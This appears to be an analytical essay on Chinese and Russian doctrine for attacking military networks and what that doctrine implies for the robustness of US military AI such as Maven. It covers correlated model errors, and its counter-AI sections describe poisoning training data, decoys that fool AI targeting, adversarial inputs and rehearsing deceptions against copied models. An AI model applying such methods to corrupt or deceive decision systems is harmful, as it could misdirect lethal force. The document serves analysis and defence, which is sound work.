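# Military doctrine that targets networks, and what it means for the robustness of military AI

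## How a networked force works and where AI sits in it

Modern armed forces fight as networks. A platform, such as a ship, aircraft, tank or drone, rarely finds, judges and strikes a target alone. It receives reports from sensors elsewhere, orders from a headquarters and its position from satellites, and it sends reports back. Chinese and Russian military writers hold that the way to beat such a force is mainly to break the connections between its platforms, rather than destroy the platforms one by one. The United States and other countries have been putting artificial intelligence (AI) into those connections. AI software now picks objects out of video, merges reports, ranks weapons against targets and drafts plans. How well this software would work during an attack on the network matters to the forces that use it and may also affect how likely the major powers are to fight.

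Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one military system often fails to carry over to another, because the label "AI" covers everything from intelligence software at a headquarters to the guidance of a single munition. One way to distinguish these systems is by their place in the kill chain, the sequence of finding a target, identifying it, deciding whether to strike, striking and assessing the result.

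Much of that chain now runs through the Maven Smart System, which the US government owns and the data-integration company Palantir develops. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces the system to Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir stepped in soon afterwards. The project still covers other work, including the models that recognise targets in images, but "Maven" in news reports usually means the Smart System.

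### One target through the kill chain

Suppose a truck carrying a missile launcher is parked beside a warehouse. A sensor has to detect it first: a drone's camera, a satellite, a ground radar, or an antenna that picks up the crew's radio. Even then, the launcher may well go unnoticed because nobody looks at the recording. Armed forces could collect this kind of data long before they could review all of it. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones recorded more video than analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed. According to CSIS, the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery.

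AI was first used in Maven to look through such recordings. Computer-vision software analyzes live drone and satellite video and draws a yellow box on the analyst's screen around anything that resembles a target. The software can only analyze what the sensors supply. The Space Review's *When the orbital layer is the kill chain* (2026) credits space systems, ahead of AI and drones, with most of the work in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began in February 2026.

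The drone's picture then goes by radio or satellite relay to a ground station, and from there over military networks to the people who need it. Maven is at the receiving end of these links. Until October 2026 the US Marine Corps' licence allowed only certain units to use it, and only over the Pentagon's network for secret traffic. A new licence opens it to every Marine command on any network the user is authorised to enter (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). How far the picture has to travel depends partly on where the computers are. In September 2026 James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, called secure computing one of the department's biggest challenges (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He wants computers in the regions where the United States expects to fight, and in containers close to the front.

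When the picture arrives, software uses a model to identify what is in it. A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values that turns an input, such as a frame of video, into an output, such as the label "missile launcher" with a confidence score of 0.93. Training happens beforehand, typically in a data centre, and adjusts those values on many examples until the outputs are mostly right. Inference is the use of the finished model on new input, which happens each time the software analyses a new frame. The two can need different computers. Secrecy makes training harder because, as Mazol noted, the Pentagon cannot use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data. In Maven, a human analyst reviews the model's label and confirms or rejects it.

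One label from one camera is weak evidence. Sensor fusion means combining reports from several sensors into one estimate of what is where. The drone sees a truck of about the right length. A radar satellite, which can see through cloud, finds a large metal object at the same spot, and a radio intercept places a missile unit within a kilometre or so. None of these reports is conclusive alone, but together they nearly are, provided that they are independent and concern the same truck. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into its version of Maven in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown a good deal since. People use "fusion" loosely, for anything from showing several feeds on one map to computing a single merged position.

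The picture also includes information from text, which officials put at about six million pages a day, Terrill reports. Maven processes it with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which developers train on huge quantities of text and code. The models search documents and answer analysts' questions in ordinary language. A former Maven technology chief has also described them taking in thousands of computer-vision detections and finding patterns over time. In the launcher example, such a pattern might be a truck that returns to the same warehouse every third night.

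A headquarters then decides what to do, a function the military calls command and control. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes it as the allocation, direction and coordination of forces by those with authority over them. American doctrine has long pictured it as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, an idea of the US Air Force officer John Boyd, and has held that the side that completes the loop faster and more accurately tends to win. Decision support systems help a commander complete the loop by turning large amounts of data into assessments or recommendations. Such systems date from the 1970s, when programmers wrote the rules by hand as decision trees. Developers now train them on data instead, as Wood and colleagues explain.

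Drinkall distinguishes systems that help with observing and orienting from those that also help with the decision itself. The US Army's TITAN ground stations are in the first group because they gather and display information. Maven and the planning prototype Thunderforge (from Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft) are in the second because they propose courses of action. For the launcher, the proposals might be to strike at once, to wait until it leaves the warehouse, or to keep watching and see who visits. An officer still makes the choice. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in March 2026, as quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. That does not settle how heavily officers rely on the software's suggestions.

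In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, the user clicks on a detected target and sees which aircraft or other weapons are in reach, with the time to strike, distance and fuel for each. An algorithm proposes and ranks these options, and the user orders the strike from the same display. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that this process once took eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand.

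AI may also run on the weapon itself, outside Maven. If a drone loses its connection to the operator on the final approach, onboard software can keep tracking the target and steer the drone toward it. Wood and colleagues discuss this as "last mile targeting".

In the last step, the user checks the result of the strike by watching the site through the same sensor feeds. Maven can also review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). If the launcher survived, it goes back on the list and the chain starts again.

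### Maven's use in 2026

Maven grew quickly. A May 2024 contract was to extend it to thousands of users at five of the US military's combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as transport (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to Mazol. By then it had also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data analysis systems, Stanley said (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*), and was spreading into logistics, force readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). NATO's operational command uses it too. Russia, China and Israel have adopted sophisticated decision support systems of their own, according to *The Data Is the Target* (Probasco and Bresnick, 2026).

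The Iran campaign was Maven's largest test so far. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that in April the Pentagon and Palantir would not comment on how the system had performed in the war, but by September Stanley was publicly crediting it with helping to reach the 13,000. These strike counts are good evidence of speed, but they don't show how many of the targets were the right ones.

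A second measure is staff size. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Because this compares exercises with a real war, the ratio probably overstates the software's benefit somewhat. Even a much smaller reduction in staff would explain why commanders want it.

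Maven's language model was Anthropic's Claude until this year, when Anthropic refused to give up contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, said that all the Maven work had moved to other models months before, and described what Maven's users thought of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

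### Why forces joined their platforms, and what there is to attack

Armed forces connected these systems because keeping them separate wasted most of their analysts' effort. Many sensors used their own data formats, which other systems could not read, and analysts sometimes carried printouts between terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that people spent 97 per cent of their time assembling the data and 3 per cent analysing it.

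A network also gives a force more ways to pair sensors with weapons. A force with ten sensors and ten weapons has ten working pairs if each weapon can use only the sensor it came with, but a hundred if any weapon can act on any sensor's report. The aircraft nearest the launcher can then strike it without having seen it. The Pentagon calls this ambition Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, and it is some way from finished. The US Government Accountability Office found in April 2025 that the department still lacked a framework to guide the effort. CSET studied ammunition resupply and air mission planning and found that the main obstacle in both was access to data, much of which individual units keep in slides and in spreadsheets of their own design.

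By the same arithmetic, an attack on the network removes more sensor-weapon pairs than an attack on a single platform. Shooting down one of the ten sensors removes ten pairs and leaves ninety. Cutting the network leaves every sensor and weapon undamaged but reduces the force to ten pairs at best, and to fewer if its platforms have come to depend on the network to work at all.

An opponent can attack the links by jamming, which adds noise so that the receiver cannot pick out the signal, or by spoofing, which replaces the signal with a false one. A jammed drone can usually detect that it has lost satellite navigation, but a spoofed drone may calculate a wrong position and fly on. The opponent can also attack the data and the models. The useful measure there is robustness, meaning performance when an opponent chooses the conditions, which can differ greatly from performance in an ordinary test.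 A model that correctly labels 95 of 100 photographs of launchers may do far worse once the launcher crews know about it and start hanging nets and plywood on their trucks.

Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause makes many units fail at the same time. Ten drones that run the same navigation software can all get lost together, which would seldom happen if each used a different system. Michael had a mild version of this in mind when he called the Pentagon's reliance on a single language model a mistake. If that model had fallen behind its rivals, everyone using it would have been worse off at once.

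In a silent failure, the system keeps giving confident, wrong output without raising an alarm. The deadliest known targeting error of the Iran war was a failure of this kind, although AI may have had no part in it. On 28 February 2026, a US cruise missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare reports that a preliminary Central Command assessment found that US intelligence maps had never recorded the building's conversion from part of a military base. Officials told *The New York Times* that human error was a likelier cause than new technology. As far as the public account goes, nothing on the map marked the entry as out of date.

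Strategists use three terms to describe how a force's strength or weakness affects the chance of war. Deterrence means discouraging an attack by convincing the potential attacker that it would lose more than it gained. Deterrence by denial does this by making the attack unlikely to succeed, rather than by threatening punishment afterwards. First-strike stability means that neither side in a crisis would gain by attacking first.

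## How Chinese and Russian doctrine attacks a network

Chinese officers learned to think about beating networks by watching American wars. *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (Engstrom, 2018), a study by the research organisation RAND, traces the idea through textbooks, journals, newspapers and white papers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The two most important wars were those of 1991, when a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, and 1999, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia until it withdrew from Kosovo. PLA writers noticed the stealth aircraft and guided bombs, but also that the winners had not needed to annihilate the losers' armies. Yugoslavia's army survived the bombing fairly intact. Coalition aircraft did destroy Iraqi columns on the road out of Kuwait, but in the Chinese reading Iraq's army had already stopped working as a force by then,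 and the coalition could have freed Kuwait without that slaughter.

Neither war fully supports the lesson. The coalition in 1991 still sent in ground troops, who fought for about 100 hours, and historians disagree about how much the paralysis of Yugoslavia's military contributed to Belgrade's surrender. Damage to the power grid and the loss of Russian diplomatic support are rival explanations. In both wars, the side that paralysed its enemy was also far stronger, whereas China would be using the approach against the United States, which led the winning side both times.

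PLA authors drew two concepts from these wars. The first, systems confrontation, is the idea that modern war is a contest between whole operational systems, each combining command, reconnaissance, strike, information and support forces. The contest extends beyond land, sea and air to space, computer networks, the electromagnetic spectrum and the minds of the people fighting. The second, system destruction warfare, is their theory of how to win it. An enemy "loses the will and ability to resist" once its operational system stops functioning, so the attacker tries to paralyse that system through physical strikes, jamming and hacking, or by breaking morale. PLA authors now put control of information ahead of control of the air, land and sea, whereas 20th-century commanders needed control of the air first.

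### The operational system and its parts

Most of the Chinese texts divide an operational system into five component systems. Some list four and others seven, but Engstrom found essentially the same functions in every version. The PLA would assemble a complete operational system for a particular campaign rather than maintain one in peacetime.

The five parts began as a template for China's own force. In *Emulating China's Systems Confrontation Warfare Concept for U.S. Army Training*, a June 2025 article for the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command, Freese instead uses them to list what the PLA would probably attack in an American force.

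| Component system | What it contains (Engstrom) | Likely targets in an opposing force (Freese) |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Commanders and staffs, command posts, the information systems they use | National and theatre command centres, joint task force headquarters |
| Firepower strike | Air, missile, sea, land and space forces | Airfields, theatre missiles, artillery, satellite navigation |
| Information confrontation | Units that attack and defend information | Communications satellites, military networks, tactical radios |
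| Reconnaissance intelligence | Sensors in space, in the air, at sea and on the ground | Satellite ground stations, drones, intelligence units |
| Support | Logistics, equipment and information support | Ports, airfields, rail hubs, supply columns |

Damage to software such as Maven would affect at least three rows, because the software processes the reconnaissance, ranks the weapons and informs the headquarters.

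Chinese authors use "1 + 1 > 2" as shorthand for the idea that a well-joined operational system is worth more than the sum of its parts. If an enemy badly damages one of the subsystems, the whole can become worth less than that sum, or "1 + 1 < 2". The earlier count of sensor-weapon pairs illustrates the first inequality, since two ships, each with one radar and one launcher, have two working pairs when separate and four when joined.

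The second inequality can hold because the network encourages habits that depend on it. Suppose one ship has switched off its radar to stay hidden and relies on the other's. Cutting the link then leaves a single pair instead of two, at least until the radar is back on, so the ships are worse off than if they had never been linked. The 18th Airborne Corps' small targeting cell has the same problem more severely, because without Maven it is just about 20 people.

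### The four kinds of target

Before choosing targets, PLA planners are supposed to work out how much the enemy's system depends on each of its parts and where the bottlenecks are. This is difficult because they need to know the enemy's network nearly as well as the enemy does. Engstrom found four kinds of target in the literature and ranked them in a general order of importance, which PLA authors still debate. We can return to the missile launcher parked beside a warehouse with an American drone overhead, this time from the launcher crew's point of view.

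Information flow comes first because every other function depends on it. PLA authors name key data links and important information network sites as targets, and they seem to care most about the links that keep commanders up to date. Here that could mean jamming the relay between the drone and its ground station, so that the drone keeps filming but headquarters can't see the video. Once a subsystem is "information isolated", it can't do its job, and when enough of them are isolated, the whole force responds more slowly and strikes less.

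The essential elements come next. These are the capabilities without which the system is useless. The literature is vague about what they are for an enemy, perhaps because every enemy differs or because the subject is sensitive. Its lists for the PLA's own system include command and control, reconnaissance, firepower, manoeuvre, protection and support. One textbook warns that a system can become useless when its elements "fail or make mistakes". The mention of mistakes is important for AI because software can label the launcher a fuel truck without failing in any way that a technician would notice.

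The operational architecture is the physical side of those capabilities: the command posts, radars, relay stations and launchers, and the networks they form. The texts don't clearly separate the elements from the architecture. Attacking the architecture is the part of the doctrine closest to ordinary war. It means destroying many physical targets, which Engstrom notes could take many successful precision strikes across a wide battlefield.

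The last kind of target is time sequence and tempo. PLA writers hold that every operational system runs a cycle of reconnaissance, control, attack and evaluation, which is close to what Western officers call the kill chain. An attacker can disrupt this cycle by choosing when to strike, for example by destroying a weapon just before it receives its orders. The enemy then has to notice the loss, find another weapon and start again. Suppose the Americans need 20 minutes from detection to strike, and a Chinese launcher will stay where it is for 30. If Chinese fighters drive off the chosen aircraft in minute 18 and the Americans have to start again, their second attempt won't be ready until minute 38, after the launcher has gone. The attack fails even though every link in the American network still works. Tempo is a looser idea that includes withdrawing so that an enemy's assault hits nothing,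 or massing elite units so that the enemy has to hurry.

PLA authors also consider the case in which China has the weaker operational system. They advise compensating with greater numbers and concentrating the best units and weapons in the main force.

### Later versions

Freese gives a different order of attack from Engstrom. The PLA would attack command and control first, then advanced weapons, then support, and would finally try to break morale. Freese also calls the information network a top priority, so the practical difference may be small. Freese adds that once an attacker has paralysed the enemy and isolated its formations, it can surround and annihilate them. The writers Engstrom cites insist that victory doesn't require annihilation, but an army that has paralysed its enemy may still choose to annihilate it.

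Freese's list of strategic targets includes nuclear command and communications, although this is a US Army analyst's judgement of what the PLA might attack, not a Chinese target list. Freese also writes that an American exercise force imitating the PLA would first target the opposing commander's thinking, by restricting access to accurate information and supplying false information in its place. Such an attack would cut some of the network's connections and use those that still work to deceive the commander.

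*System Destruction Warfare and the PLA* (Wuthnow, 2026), a briefing at the US National Defense University, describes two newer concepts. Multi-domain integrated joint operations combine conventional precision strike with big data, AI and other new technology to assess and then target an enemy's operational system. Multi-domain precision warfare is a new core operational concept. Wuthnow says China's growing stock of long-range missiles, stealth fighters and modern warships makes both it and system destruction warfare possible. The two newer concepts add to the older theory rather than replace it. They give the attacker software that would help with the demanding first step of finding the bottlenecks.

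The PLA calls its wider programme of using AI throughout its operations "intelligentization". It follows mechanization, which meant acquiring modern weapons in quantity, and informatization, which meant connecting those weapons digitally. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals and newspapers with PLA ties. Many dealt with putting AI into China's own kill chains. *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper, ran one or two articles a month on the subject.

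### Attacking the AI itself

On 20 May 2025 *PLA Daily* also published an article by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie on how to attack an enemy's AI, which the newspaper calls counter-AI operations (listed in Morris, Gao and Wei, 2025, *PLA Watch #5*). Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* probably describes the same article in more detail. The concept, known in English as counter-AI warfare, has three parts, which target data, algorithms and computing power.

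Attacks on data corrupt a model's training data or its inputs. An attacker can add false examples to the training data, feed junk into the stream that a working model analyses, or alter the object that the sensors observe. The article's examples of the last method include coatings and emitters that give a vehicle the radar, heat and visual appearance of another type, and even its engine vibration. The attacker does not have to break into a computer to do this, because the enemy's own sensors collect the false data and pass it on.

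Attacks on algorithms exploit the way a model reaches its output. The attacker crafts inputs that the model handles badly, or interferes with the reward signals that some systems use to determine which behaviour to prefer, so that those systems waste time on searches that find nothing. Other PLA commentators recommend probing an enemy's algorithms to learn how they decide, then manoeuvring in ways that don't fit the patterns in their training. Such manoeuvres can also surprise a human staff, but it may realise sooner what is happening.

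Attacks on computing power can be hard or soft. A hard attack hits a data centre or its links with a missile or a cyberattack. A soft attack floods the battlefield with electromagnetic noise and false signals, so that the enemy's limited computers are tied up processing useless data and decisions are delayed.

*PLA Daily* argued that the most reliable approach is to attack data, algorithms and computing power together. One plausible reason is that each can help make up for damage to the others. Engineers who discover poisoned data can retrain the model if they still have the computing power, and a force that loses a data centre can fall back on a smaller model if its data is still good.

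Counter-AI warfare fits fairly easily within system destruction warfare. Data is part of the flow of information, models help reconnaissance or command work, and data centres are physical nodes. But the intended result is different. Attacks on most of Engstrom's targets would cut an enemy off or delay it, whereas corrupted data or a fooled model could lead it to act on time but wrongly, while its intact network spreads the error to everyone.

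The PLA has begun to practise some of this. Defense One reports that an air force drone regiment added real and fake targets to its drills in August 2023 to make pilots tell them apart. It also reports that decoys fooled AI-assisted targeting in an exercise at the Zhurihe training base. In April 2025, *PLA Daily* warned its own readers that commanders can come to depend on AI and amplify the biases in its training data. It recommended war games in which officers practise overruling bad advice.

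### Disorganization and reflexive control

Russian officers use the word disorganization to mean disrupting an enemy's command and control so that its forces cannot act together. Disorganization is the stated primary aim of Russian electronic warfare, which tries to suppress the systems an enemy uses to command troops and weapons while protecting Russia's own. The idea predates the wars that the Chinese studied. In the 1970s and 1980s the Soviet army prepared for what Western analysts called radioelectronic combat, in which jammers, artillery and aircraft would divide up an enemy's headquarters and radio links as targets. The US Army estimated at the time that the goal was to knock out at least half of an enemy's command and weapons-control communications.

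Soviet military science borrowed from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, and pictured command as a loop much like Boyd's. An attacker may only need to slow this loop. If a brigade takes three hours to complete it and the battle changes every two, each order is based on a situation that has passed. Direction-finding teams locate the brigade's radios, and planners decide which to jam, which to shell and which to leave working so they can listen in. When the main attack comes, the brigade still has its guns and battalions but can't get the guns to fire in support of the battalions.

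Reflexive control manipulates the same loop through its inputs. The Soviet mathematician and psychologist Vladimir Lefebvre developed the theory in the 1960s. An attacker works out how an opponent reasons, then supplies information that will lead the opponent, by its own reasoning, to a choice that suits the attacker. An army that wants enemy reserves out of the south might stage a river crossing in the north, with bridging trucks, radio chatter and some artillery fire. The enemy commander, whose headquarters is still working normally, collects the reports, weighs them sensibly and sends the reserves north. Unlike ordinary deception, which may only hide the truth, reflexive control aims at a particular decision, so the attacker needs a good model of the person or staff making it.

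Electronic warfare helps by blocking true reports that would contradict the staged ones. If jamming keeps a reconnaissance drone from showing an empty riverbank, the enemy has only the staged radio chatter to go on. But disorganization and reflexive control can conflict, because a headquarters that has lost every link can't receive false reports either. A planner who wants both has to choose carefully which channels to leave open.

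In the 1990s the Russian officer S. Leonenko considered how computers would affect reflexive control. Leonenko thought a computer might expose a deception by processing many reports quickly and accurately, but might also be easier to fool because it lacks human intuition. AI-based decision support strengthens the case for both possibilities, and it is still unclear which effect is greater. A system that compares many data sources should catch a crude fake. But unlike a human commander, software can be copied, and it tends to respond to the same input in much the same way each time, so an attacker who obtains a copy can rehearse deceptions against it.

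### Where the two doctrines differ

Chinese and Russian doctrines both call for attacking an enemy's command and information systems early, with a combination of jamming and explosive weapons. Both countries expect a disrupted enemy to be much easier to defeat.

The Chinese theory is broader. It starts from the whole operational system, including fuel and ports, and also guides how the PLA builds its own, since the PLA expects to win with a better-integrated force. The Russian concept of disorganization is narrower and more practical. It starts from the enemy's command and assigns specialist units to disrupt it. Russia also has the more developed theory of steering an opponent's decisions, although the difference is shrinking as PLA authors write more about the cognitive domain, their term for the contest over what people perceive and believe. The Chinese concept addresses AI more explicitly.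 Russia's core ideas predate machine learning but apply to it with little change, because a model that recommends decisions is another part of the decision loop.

Chinese and Russian doctrine also differ in how much they have been tested in war. The PLA last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, before it had much of a network. Russia has tested its doctrine at length in Ukraine, with mixed results, and jamming has become constant there. Its opening strikes and cyberattacks in February 2022 disrupted Ukrainian communications, but Ukraine's forces kept fighting under central direction. Paralysis seems harder to achieve and sustain than either doctrine implies when the defender can improvise and has outside help.

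### American and allied plans

The PLA learned this principle from American campaigns. Freese notes that the US Army's own doctrine has four "defeat mechanisms" (destroy, disintegrate, isolate and displace) that closely parallel the Chinese approach. In the Army's doctrine, disintegrating an enemy means disrupting its command and control until its capabilities or its will to fight collapse.

American writers have discussed AI as a target since at least 2019. That year, Nick Wager of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency conceded that autonomy may look like an Achilles' heel but called it as much an opportunity as a vulnerability, according to Breaking Defense's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A C4ISRNET opinion article, *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025), went further and proposed a doctrine of AI countermeasures, including polluting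 China's large language models and using radio-frequency weapons on the hardware that runs its AI. In Taiwan, Chang (張) recommends in *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming* that the navy develop data contamination and tactical decoys against the PLA's AI-based planning systems. These two proposals overlap considerably with the *PLA Daily* concept, but they don't show that either government has adopted the idea.

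*Peace Disease*, a CSIS report (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), urges the United States to use more conventional network attacks in wartime, striking the PLA's classified and unclassified networks with cyber, electronic, space and long-range weapons. The aim is to exploit the authority that Chinese military commanders share with political commissars. Uncertainty about orders could set commander and commissar against each other, or headquarters against the units below.

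China's own AI would therefore have to work under the kind of attack that its officers plan to use on others, and some of those officers recognize this. The PLA authors whom Wang and colleagues reviewed worry about scarce data, weak algorithms, hidden backdoors and commanders who don't understand AI. They also describe "information cocoons" as a new source of bad decisions. In the *PLA Daily* articles of May 2025, Morris and colleagues found complaints about incompatible hardware and software, units that don't share data, and officers who rely so heavily on automated systems that they couldn't cope with a breakdown. Russia's decision support systems are exposed in the same way.

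### How far the texts can be trusted

Nearly everything above about China comes from what its officers publish, and Engstrom acknowledges the limits of these sources. Many of the systems they describe were aspirational in 2018. The texts included early-warning satellites in the reconnaissance system when China had none, and by its own account the PLA had not finished mechanizing its forces, let alone connecting them. The most authoritative documents are secret, so outsiders can't check one textbook's claim that system destruction warfare is a core part of the PLA's strategic guidelines. Engstrom's account of the four targets also relies largely on an old source, a textbook from 2012, when neither side had anything like Maven.

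The later American accounts by Freese and Wuthnow only weakly confirm Engstrom's study, because both cite it and Wuthnow's table of the four targets is taken from it. Freese does add material from translated Chinese textbooks, one of which gives the different order of attack. This suggests that PLA authors haven't settled the order, so anyone who builds a defence around a strict sequence is reading too much into the doctrine.

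Translation causes smaller difficulties. Chinese has several words for "system". A *tixi* is a large system made up of other systems and a *xitong* is a single system with a specific function, but PLA texts sometimes use both for the same thing. Defense One calls the *PLA Daily* series on AI and war "Intelligentized Warfare Panorama", while *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* calls what appears to be the same column "Perspectives on Intelligentized Warfare". Morris and colleagues write of "anti-AI warfare" where others write "counter-AI". These differences don't change the substance, but a reader who searches for one English phrase will miss part of the debate or count the same article twice.

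Editors at *PLA Daily* review its contents for agreement with military and party positions, so an article on counter-AI warfare expresses at least an acceptable view, but it is not an order or a war plan. The topic is too common for a single article to signal a decision. Of about 370 articles on military theory in the newspaper in 2023, 132 referred to intelligentization (NDU Press, 2025). Official positions can also stop matching practice. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) argues that the newspaper may no longer be able to keep its long-standing promise about human command.

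Purchasing records are somewhat better evidence, because they show where money might go. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* found that the PLA's published requests to suppliers concentrated on AI that would offset American advantages, including technology to detect US naval forces and counteract US space systems. These requests show what the PLA wants, but they don't show much about whether it received the technology or whether the technology works.

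Analysts differ on how ready the PLA is to wage system destruction warfare today. Wuthnow judges that it is in a stronger position to do so, with the ideas, organisation and technology already in place. It has anti-ship ballistic missiles, land-attack missiles, anti-satellite weapons, jammers and offensive cyber units, though many of these would be much less effective far from the Chinese mainland. Jones and colleagues are more doubtful. They expect the PLA to struggle with joint operations and with dynamic targeting, which means quickly detecting and engaging targets that nobody planned for. Wuthnow's career data support the concern about joint operations, since only 56 per cent of the senior officers serving in 2021 had held a joint post in the previous decade.

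These assessments are compatible if the PLA is good at hitting fixed targets but much worse at hitting mobile ones. In that case, a headquarters or satellite ground station at a known base near China is in serious danger, while a command post that relocates every few hours is much safer. The attacks on time sequence would probably be the hardest to carry out, since they depend on finding the right weapon in the few minutes before it fires.

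## Why network attack changes which AI failures matter most

People usually judge an AI model by its average error rate, the share of test examples it gets wrong. This is a fair guide when errors are scattered and nobody is causing them on purpose. An opponent who attacks a network wants a fault that many units share, that nobody notices and that the opponent can set off at a chosen moment. The average error rate doesn't measure whether a model has such a fault. A model that is wrong once in a hundred tries may have one even if a much less accurate model doesn't.

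### One weak step in the kill chain

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the kill chain's five steps works 95 per cent of the time and that the steps fail independently. The whole chain then works about 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵). If an opponent jams the drone's relay so that identification works only half the time, the chain works about 41 per cent of the time (0.95⁴ × 0.5).

The average reliability of the five steps has fallen much less, from 95 per cent to 86. Even halving the error rate of the other four steps, which could take years, would raise the chain's success rate only from 41 per cent to 45. This is why an attacker benefits from looking for a bottleneck, whichever of the four kinds of target in Chinese doctrine it is.

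The calculation leaves out second attempts. If headquarters sees that the video has gone, it can try again, and two independent attempts at 41 per cent give about a 65 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. But the jammer is probably still there, so the second attempt isn't independent of the first. Headquarters also won't try again if it doesn't notice the failure. For example, if the software labels the missile launcher a fuel truck, every later step can work perfectly and the launcher will still survive.

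### A hundred units with one fault

Suppose each of 100 drones has a 5 per cent chance of making a serious identification error on a mission. If the errors are independent, a mission would have 5 on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 2.2. Nine missions in ten would have between two and eight errors, and about one in ten million would have twenty or more.

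Suppose instead that all 100 drones run the same model, and that they all fail together on 5 per cent of missions and none fails on the rest. The expected number of failures per mission is still 5, but the standard deviation is about 21.8.

Most real fleets would be somewhere in between. If n units each err with probability p, and r is the correlation between any two units' errors, the variance of the number of errors is

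np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

and the standard deviation is its square root. The part before the square bracket is the variance for independent units, here 4.75. The bracket adds the effect of units erring together. A hundred units form 4,950 pairs, so even a weak correlation adds up. With r at 0.1, the standard deviation is already 7.2, more than three times the independent figure.

Ordinary testing can easily miss the difference. An evaluator who watches the fleet with the shared fault for 20 missions has more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no errors, while the independent fleet makes a few errors on almost every mission. After an error-free trial, the fleet with the shared fault looks better. It is better for missions that need all 100 drones to work, where it succeeds 95 per cent of the time and the independent fleet succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time. But forces usually buy drones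 in large numbers because they expect to lose some and want the rest to carry on.

A shared fault is much more dangerous when an opponent can exploit it. The 5 per cent is an average across missions, with the conditions that cause the failure arising only by chance. An opponent who knows those conditions can create them on the day of the main attack, when the chance of failure may then be close to 100 per cent. The same opponent would need to find and exploit up to 100 different faults to have the same effect on the independent fleet.

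Two drones that share a model can still have an error correlation, r, below 1, because they usually look at different scenes and one may err while the other doesn't. Their errors coincide when both scenes contain something the model handles badly, such as heavy snow. An opponent can make errors coincide by putting the same misleading pattern on every truck, so the correlation that evaluators measure in peacetime may be well below the correlation in a war.

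### How alike the mistakes are

Researchers have measured r for language models, though mostly on quiz and forecasting questions rather than military tasks. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), ten copies of a small language model bet on the answers to factual questions, and their errors had a correlation of about 0.70. Dividing the number of copies by the bracketed term above shows that they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding copies up to 40 made almost no difference. The questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, which may have inflated the correlation. Part of the cause was a routine training step that steers a model toward the answers people prefer, which raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one family of models.

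Buying from several suppliers helps less than one might hope. Begin and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.40 between different small models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between larger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google across 568 forecasting questions. These figures partly reflect shared luck, since an event that surprises one sensible forecaster tends to surprise the rest in the same direction.

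*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by counting how often two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer. On one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies, so a buyer who chooses models for their accuracy can end up with more correlated errors. In the earlier illustration, lowering each drone's error rate from 5 per cent to 3 while raising r from 0.2 to 0.6 would cut the expected number of errors by two fifths but raise the standard deviation from about 10 to 13.

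A force can end up with a shared fault even if no one is careless. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring method can look like the best choice to each organisation that adopts it, yet leave them all worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. Each headquarters has good reason to want the most accurate model, which is the same for all of them.

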